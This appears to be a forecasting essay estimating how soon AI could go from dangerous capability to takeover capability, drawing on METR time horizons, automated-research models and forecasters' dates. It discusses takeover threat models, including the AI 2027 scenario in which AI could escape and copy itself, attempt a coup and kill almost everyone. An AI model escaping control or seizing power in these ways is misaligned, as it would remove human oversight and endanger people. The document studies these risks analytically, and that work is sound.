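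"When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote in a comment quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. Yet the noise has a limited effect on the projected time until AI's time horizon reaches one work month. With the horizon doubling every 130.8 days, that would take 1.8 years if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5.3 hours, and half a year if it were 66 hours. Using only the private tasks adds about three months.

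The doubling time matters more and seems more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. He could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

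Even perfectly measured doublings may not all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. The trend since 2023 begins with versions of GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes, so some of its speed may come from models crossing this easier range. Models since early 2025 have had horizons longer than 30 minutes.

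### Real work is messier than the tests

METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified, and scored by computer. Most work isn't like that, and AI does worse on the messier tasks even within METR's set. The human times also come from people new to the material. When METR timed fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore do only what an experienced employee could do in about 30 to 90 minutes.

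The November update tested judgement more directly. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links these weak results to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. The method works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. Takeover would need a lot of that kind of judgement, and AIs would have little chance to practise it with quick feedback.

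Epoch AI found a similar gap in office work. It gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the most forceful case against the extrapolations. He compares data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own companies with METR-style horizons. He estimates those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks, while the companies' figures at that time were about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

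The effect on the interval depends on whether the gap between tested and real-work horizons is growing. If takeover requires a work month of real, messy work, and the real-work horizon stays 33 times shorter than the tested one, AI needs five more doublings, which add 1.8 years on the 130.8-day trend. AI would then reach the work month a little over three years after February 2026, rather than 1.4 years after. If real-work horizons are also growing more slowly than tested ones, as Naam says OpenAI's did between June and October, the interval could be much longer.

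Kwa and colleagues found no sign of slower progress on the messier half of their tasks, but even those tasks were quite tidy, and four months is a short time for measuring a trend. Naam's data also exclude Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures and may be ahead. His evidence is a good reason to distrust the shortest numbers in the table, but it is weaker evidence about the growth rate.

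### Does the trend speed up?

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect each one to be quicker than the last, which would make growth faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes D days and each one after it takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

D × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r)

When r is below 1, this total never exceeds D ÷ (1 − r), however many doublings there are. With D at 130.8 days and r at 0.9, AI would reach every horizon, including an infinite one, within 3.6 years. The table shows how much r matters, starting from a 12-hour horizon.

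| End horizon | Years if each doubling takes 10% longer | Years if doublings are constant | Years if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month, 167 hours | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Work year, 2,000 hours | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 work years, 200,000 hours | 10.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

The shape of the time-horizon curve barely affects forecasts of when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month of work, but it determines the forecasts for very long tasks. In February 2026, METR found that changing one setting for the curve's shape in the AI Futures Model, which relied on the time-horizon trend, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

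There are two reasons to expect an infinite horizon. The first is Cotra's point about splitting up long projects, since an AI that has learned to plan and delegate has much less left to learn between month-long and year-long projects. The second comes from the slope of METR's curve. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so if an AI's success rate falls no faster with length than a person's does, there is no length at which the AI starts to fall behind. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the human slope, but adds that the trend in slopes is noisy and became statistically significant across companies only with that model.

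It is unclear so far whether growth in task length is continuously accelerating. In March 2025, METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In later estimates, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, falling from 196 days to 130.8 to 88.6. But part of that drop came from a change in the set of tasks used. For the period since 2023, the old set gave 165 days and the new one 131, mainly because estimates for GPT-4 fell while those for GPT-5 rose. The 110-day doubling time reported in November is no faster than the pace already measured since 2024. That fits a single jump in speed, perhaps from the spread of reinforcement learning, at least as well as it fits continuous acceleration.

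The best argument for further acceleration, which comes from outside these data, is that AI now does a growing share of AI research. Cotra estimated in November 2026 that AI was making Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as fast. If that speed-up keeps growing, it would shorten later doublings. A constant doubling time of about four months is therefore a fair assumption for the next year or so, but a poor one for extrapolating to tasks that take a century of work.

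### A forecast that avoids time horizons

METR's response to this sensitivity was to build a simpler forecasting model with eight inputs, where the AI Futures Model has 33, and without time horizons. Its central quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, and AI is so fast that it never holds them up, so

labor speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

The model assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means a labor speed-up of 1.33 to 2. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, and raising it from 50% to 99% takes three to eight orders of magnitude more. At the model's starting pace, with training compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, the increase to 99% would take roughly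 three to seven and a half years. That estimate leaves out automated research, which would shorten the time, and diminishing returns, which would lengthen it.

The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032, about six years after a harm date of 2026. That is later than the task-length trend suggests, partly because Thomas Kwa, who built the model, deliberately left out full automation and any improvement in AI's judgement about which research to pursue. He put little weight on the exact year, but thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

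His starting values now look too low, at least for one company. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up is right, the formula gives an f of about 90% for Anthropic in November 2026. Getting from there to 99% would take between 1.6 and 4.4 orders of magnitude, or 1.4 to four years at the model's original pace, which would bring the date forward to between 2028 and 2030. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and a fivefold speed-up would give an f of only 80%.

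## What models of AI-driven AI research imply

AI companies already use AI for much of the research that produces its successors. If better AI makes that research faster, calculations that assume today's pace of progress will overestimate the interval. Forecasts that account for this speedup have become very short. In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The middle of that range, 50%, implies an interval of about 1.3 years from September 2026, or 2.6 years from May 2025. The forecast relies heavily on an assessment of one company, which kept most of the key evidence confidential. It also assumes that research can keep speeding up without a matching increase in chips.

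### The software feedback loop

Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) describes the balance between these effects with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

For software to double once more, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort rises in step with software. The next doubling then requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, but twice as much effort is available, so it takes

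2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. When r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. When r is below 1, progress slows down unless something else, such as more chips, keeps it going.

The table shows the effect over ten doublings, which improve efficiency about a thousandfold. At the March 2025 growth rate of threefold a year, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. In the last column, automated research is assumed to start out at five times that pace.

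| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings, compared with the first | Starting at the 2025 pace | Starting five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 times as long | 2.8 years | 7 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 times | 3.7 years | 9 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 times | 6.3 years | 15 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 times | 15.5 years | 37 months |

Davidson's 2023 fit to past spending on software research amounts to an r of 1.25. That is enough for acceleration, but it describes a period when companies were buying more chips for experiments as well as hiring more researchers. In a loop that runs on software alone, the chips stay the same and only labor grows. Economists often represent this with a Cobb-Douglas formula:

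research effort = labor^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

If compute is fixed and labor grows in step with software, software doublings get faster only when a × r is greater than 1. If labor and compute are equally important, a is 0.5, so r would have to exceed 2. At an r of 1.25, each doubling would take 23% longer than the last, and the first ten together would take about 30 times as long as the first alone.

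That result is too pessimistic if better software makes AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous. With the same values of a and r, the loop would accelerate if each doubling of efficiency more than tripled useful research labor. Whether the loop accelerates therefore depends on how much labor each gain in AI ability adds, as well as on r. Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns this effect on labor.

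### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model focuses on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The AI Futures Project expects improvements in taste to drive most of any software explosion. Davidson and Houlden rely more on past trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. Unlike the AI Futures Model, their model doesn't let the company's supply of chips grow.

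The model divides progress into three stages. Stage 1 runs from the present to the Automated Coder. The original version estimated when that milestone would arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend, with adjustments for automation and for slower growth in chips and staff. Since August 2026, the forecasters have given more weight to how much AI speeds up coders. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates that month were that AI doubled coders' speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

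Stage 2 runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also has the research taste of the best human researcher. The stage's length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when chips for experiments are scarce, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

In Stage 3, AI improves itself without human researchers. It passes Top-Expert-Dominating AI on the way to superintelligence, defined as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the fastest simulations, taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, so improvements in taste alone make each doubling of ability quicker than the last. In other simulations, the intelligence explosion slows down too early, and AI needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

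With Eli Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%. He reasoned that the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and that a company with vast amounts of AI labor could shift to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo considered the model the best available, but trusted its takeoff forecasts less than its date for the Automated Coder.

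The group revised its model in August 2026, which made the simulated takeoffs somewhat slower. In earlier versions, AI benefited from a software improvement immediately, but a company usually has to train a model with the new method first. The revised version simulates those training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, suspected that it still left out other unavoidable delays, so he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations.

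### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Many of the model's settings were educated guesses, because outsiders knew little about how AI was affecting research inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look so far. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

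METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The overall judgement is less precise than that interval suggests, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

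Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the underlying rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview could explain the public models alone, but he thinks the internal models rule out that explanation.

The cause of the speed-up matters more for the interval than its exact size, because only a speed-up caused by AI can reinforce itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025.

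Outsiders can't check the reasons for that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks too.

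The acceleration probably began well before the assessment ended. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### From twofold progress to a tenfold labor speed-up

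A doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Cotra works backwards from the doubling to that increase in three steps.

Cotra first separates software from hardware. If training compute is still growing at the same rate, better algorithms must account for the whole increase in pace. In METR's simple forecasting model, training compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency grows fivefold. At those rates, software would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast to double the overall pace, which agrees with Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the total speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

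She then separates labor from experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so making them ten times faster doesn't make software improve ten times as fast. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, the labor speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, so speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times requires speeding up labor 4 to 9 times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies have kept up the old pace partly by hiring more people, but they haven't doubled their rate of hiring. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the labor speed-up is about tenfold. She stresses that ten times the speed is worth far more than ten times the staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

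Anthropic's employees informally report that its internal models make them about twelve times as fast, which is surprisingly close to her estimate. But people may overestimate how much AI helps them. A controlled trial would be better evidence, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot of one. METR randomly assigned participants to spend eight hours speeding up a fine-tuning script with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of Opus 4.6, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't confirm a total speed-up of ten. It suggests that newer models are still making researchers much faster, at least on a task with an easily measured result.

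Cotra's estimate is sensitive to the supply of experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labor has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. For software to improve 2.6 times as fast with experiment compute on trend, labor has to be 5.7 times as fast. If Anthropic has twice as much experiment compute as the trend implies, labor has to be only 3.2 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have good reason to give them more chips. On his figures, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

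METR's finding about training compute doesn't address this objection, because the chips a company uses for experiments are separate from those it uses for its main training runs. If Tadepalli is right, AI and chips are speeding up research together, and the loop may weaken when the company can't get enough extra chips.

### Could the speed-up be a one-time gain?

Anthropic may have doubled its pace by adopting a method that OpenAI had already adopted. nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, that OpenAI's ECI scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. This followed the introduction of reasoning models, which companies train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's scores show a similar change in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so the two doublings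 do not make the industry's leading models improve four times as fast.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

On this reading, progress would continue at the new rate but would not keep accelerating. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI helped in late 2025, but it attributes most of the present pace to AI. Its view deserves more weight because it has seen data that nostalgebraist could not. Still, the public data can't rule out the alternative, and one year is a short time to distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration.

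Even a one-time jump in the pace of progress would shorten the interval. In the middle case among the compute-centric estimates, full automation is four orders of magnitude of effective compute away. AI would cover that distance in about 3.5 years at the 2025 pace, 2.5 years at 1.4 times that pace, and 1.8 years at twice that pace. These figures assume, as the AI Futures Model does, that the rate at which ECI rises is proportional to the rate at which effective compute gains orders of magnitude.

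### OpenAI's pretraining record

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how far off its predictions are. OpenAI has released the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous four years.

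AI kept improving during the slow period. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3.

The steep part could therefore reflect OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, in similar terms. If so, much of the drop reflects delayed human work, and the recent slope should not continue for long.

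The measurement may also be unreliable. GPT-4o splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which may make their scores hard to compare, and the sample of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that AI's abilities are growing seven times as fast, and OpenAI's scores on the ECI show no matching change in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in early December that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. They offered this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than METR's full reports. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve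 and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether.

The loss record still shows that a second leading company has made rapid gains in a different part of training. But it is weak evidence that AI caused those gains, and it gives no direct way to calculate an interval.

### The November forecasts

METR's assessment surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now think AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

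They used several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the labor speed-up gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
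| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the labor speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR estimates, several of the dates will be too early.

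Another weakness of selecting simulations is that a model that gave the observed speed-up so little chance was probably missing something. Keeping only its fastest simulations gives a good forecast if they are fast for the right reasons, which they are not if Anthropic sped up because reinforcement learning arrived late. Lifland and colleagues also found that the forecast moves later if they require simulations to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 as well. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and had not settled on an explanation for the earlier model's mistake.

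### Can the loop keep accelerating?

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Davidson now considers it much more likely that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow. He examines each link in the feedback loop separately.

The link from better AI to more research labor looks much stronger than he had thought, because the supply of research labor grew very quickly while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress. A strong link could sustain the feedback loop even when r and labor's share of research are both modest.

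He has changed his mind less about whether extra labor produces much more research when chips are limited. Anthropic doubled its pace of progress without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that more labor barely helps. This doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will eventually cap progress at several times today's pace. Also, some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. If so, software can't keep improving quickly unless training compute grows too.

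Davidson thinks the remaining link, from research effort to better AI, is a bit stronger. If AI did not cause the recent acceleration, then unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot, each unit of research must be producing more progress than before, which would also strengthen the loop. Davidson finds the evidence for an explosion real but not overwhelming, and is less confident of one than Lifland and colleagues are.

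The interval could be short even if a shortage of chips capped the pace of software progress. Suppose the cap were five times the 2025 pace, and training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow by about three orders of magnitude a year, and AI would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in 1.3 years. For the interval to be much longer, the shortage would have to start limiting software progress soon, while it was still close to its current pace. METR saw no sign of that happening over the next year.

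Progress could slow even with plenty of chips, because new ideas get harder to find. By Cotra's own argument, researchers have to keep getting faster just to maintain a faster rate of progress. If AI's research skills level off, the pace will fall back. Research taste could well improve more slowly than coding has, because it is harder to train.

Training takes time too, however good the researchers are. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. If AI needs four more generations to cross the takeover threshold, and each has to help design the next, training alone takes 12 to 16 months. Companies can shorten this by overlapping runs and improving existing models with further training, but takeoffs of a few weeks are still hard to believe unless the AI is already close to the threshold when the loop begins.

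Over several years, AI could relieve the shortage of chips by helping to design and make them. Lifland's December estimate reflects this. He added 17 percentage points to the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder, but only four to the chance within one year.

### The resulting interval

The forecasts don't date the harm threshold, so the intervals in the table are calculations that combine the forecasts with two start dates: May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards, and September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made their firmest judgements of danger. The rows based on r assume that the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in July 2027, that research then starts at five times the 2025 pace, and that superintelligence is ten software doublings away, a number chosen for illustration.

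| Basis | Endpoint | Years from May 2025 | Years from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Superintelligence, between about 2033 and 2035 | 8 to 10 | 7 to 9 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, around the end of 2027 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| r = 1.5 | Superintelligence, January 2028 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| r = 1 | Superintelligence, October 2028 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
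| r = 0.8 | Superintelligence, August 2030 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

The December figure is rough because it adds a typical takeoff time to the median date of the Automated Coder, and the sum of two medians is not generally the median of the sum. The November figure uses the middle of the forecasters' range. For a forecaster who gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, the median interval is longer. The mean is probably longer for all the forecasters, since some of the remaining probability falls many years later.

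The most reasonable reading of these models is an interval of one and a half to four years from September 2026. The lower end requires AI to keep speeding up its own development through 2027. The upper end allows for weak returns to research but still assumes that AI automates research soon. If it doesn't, the interval could be longer than four years.

The choice of start date now has a much larger relative effect. Starting in May 2025 instead of September 2026 adds 16 months in every row, which lengthens the interval by less than a fifth on Lifland's December 2025 forecast but doubles it on the November 2026 forecast.

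## What forecasters' own dates imply

Some forecasters publish dates or probabilities for very powerful AI based on their overall judgement rather than a single model. Hardly any of them give a date for the harm threshold, so the intervals below again start in September 2026. The intervals range from just over a year to more than twenty years, partly because the forecasts are for different events, from superintelligence to the transformation of the whole economy.

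### The dates in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusual in giving dates for both thresholds. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models that are increasingly good at AI research. The dates below come from the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

| Date in the scenario | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Hack well, and give terrorists substantial help in designing biological weapons |
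| January 2027 | Possibly survive and copy itself if it escaped |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human coders at lower cost |
| July 2027 | Guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon, once somebody has retrained it for that |
| August 2027 | Outperform the best human AI researchers |
| December 2027 | Far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task, and plausibly launch a coup |
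| Mid-2030 | Kill almost everyone |

In the scenario, the first model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of being trained to write code and browse the web. If that model marks the harm threshold and December 2027 marks the takeover threshold, the gap between them is two years. If the harm threshold requires a model that can effectively help amateurs, the gap is five months. As of September 2026, December 2027 is 15 months away.

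It is unclear whether the AI could take over in December 2027. It could plausibly attempt a coup that month, but people could still probably switch it off, so it prefers to gain influence by giving good advice. Still, the scenario describes this as probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return comes around then, and that the next two years are spent mostly on building factories and robots. At first the AI directs human workers, and by the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month. He also said the team hadn't thought much about the exact length of the delay.

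The forecasters called 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. They also thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. If it began in January 2027, as in the scenario, the interval starting in September 2026 would last between six months and a little over five years.

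Lifland's forecasts show that published medians can mislead. When he spoke to AXRP, his median dates for the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI were about three years apart, but his median wait between them was about 1.25 years. His median wait from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, but he gave a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more.

### How reality has compared with the scenario

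AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. The score for how much AI was speeding up research was especially low. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the size of the effect, not about how fast it was growing. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the overall pace was 70% to 90% of the scenario's by mid-2026.

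If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its planned speed from its publication in April 2025, the events it sets in December 2027 would happen around May 2029, 2.7 years after September 2026. At 90%, they would happen around April 2028, 1.6 years after that September. Both figures assume a steady pace. The 2.7-year figure already looks out of date, because by November the AI Futures Project thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

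Hacking ability has arrived earlier than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2, a model nearly as good as the best human hackers that can run in thousands of copies. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* likens Claude Mythos Preview to Agent-2. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, nine months before OpenBrain's decision in the scenario. That spring, the tracker listed 27 of the 53 predictions it follows as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. Most of the others were just beginning to come true or were too early to test.

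This affects the interval because the dates of the two thresholds can change by different amounts. If dangerous hacking arrives nine months early and superintelligence arrives on schedule, the interval for cyberattacks is nine months longer than in the scenario.

### Christiano's one in three

Paul Christiano's forecast is nearly as short. In November 2026, he told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Counted from September 2026, that is about a one-in-three chance of an interval of about 14 months or less, if development does not slow down.

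He did not give a median. Suppose the chance stays at one in three for every year in which superintelligence has not yet arrived. The probability that it arrives within T years is then

1 − (2/3)^T

If the yearly chance stays constant, the cumulative probability reaches 50% after 1.7 years, in the summer of 2028, and 70% after three years. The median interval from September 2026 would then be 1.9 years. But the yearly chance probably won't stay constant. If AI-driven research takes off, most of the probability belongs in the next year or two. If several years pass without it, the feedback loop is probably weaker than Christiano fears, and the chance for each later year should fall.

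His main reason is that companies are automating AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of labor that goes into it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he changed his view because of METR's finding on the pace of progress at Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

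Neither development is direct evidence about whether AI could overthrow governments. Computers can check answers in mathematics, and METR studied only one company. The AI Futures Project also relies heavily on METR's report, so its forecast and Christiano's are not independent. But Christiano expects automated research to produce political skill, possibly without training the AI anywhere outside a data centre, so his forecast does not depend on AI having already shown that skill.

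His 10% risk of takeover within a year allows for companies slowing down, but the one-in-three chance of superintelligence applies only if they don't, so dividing the first by the second doesn't give the chance that a superintelligence would take over. If companies go ahead at full speed without precautions, he puts the yearly risk at significantly more than 10%.

Christiano also thinks people can still lengthen the interval. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he expects to take months, possibly as long as a year. According to Constantin, Christiano said that very unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. A one-year pause on algorithms would probably lengthen the interval by less than a year, because companies could keep adding chips.

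### Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, expects superintelligence by 2030. This implies an interval of at most 3.3 years if he means the start of 2030, or 4.3 years if he means the end. He doesn't think today's AI is close to replacing most workers. He accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and notes that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

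He argues that AI research is one of the exceptions because researchers can measure progress in it. They can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Better learning methods also tend to work far beyond the task that inspired them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation but also works for general text and images. AI that is good at AI research could therefore make AI better at everything else.

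Patel imagines that such research could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, so progress would be roughly six times as fast as the average since 2020. He expects AI to be as generally capable as people, and on its way to surpassing them at everything, within a year of something like GPT-7 or GPT-8.

Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't cheat, and then finding data to train on. Patel replies that most improvements in pretraining data have come from better filtering and AI-generated data. Machine learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did.

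This answers the problem of data well but the problem of measures less well. In METR's November tests, AI was poor at designing new tests of AI, which is close to the skill Wu has in mind. If people have to keep supplying good measures, research will speed up less than Patel expects, and superintelligence could easily arrive after 2030.

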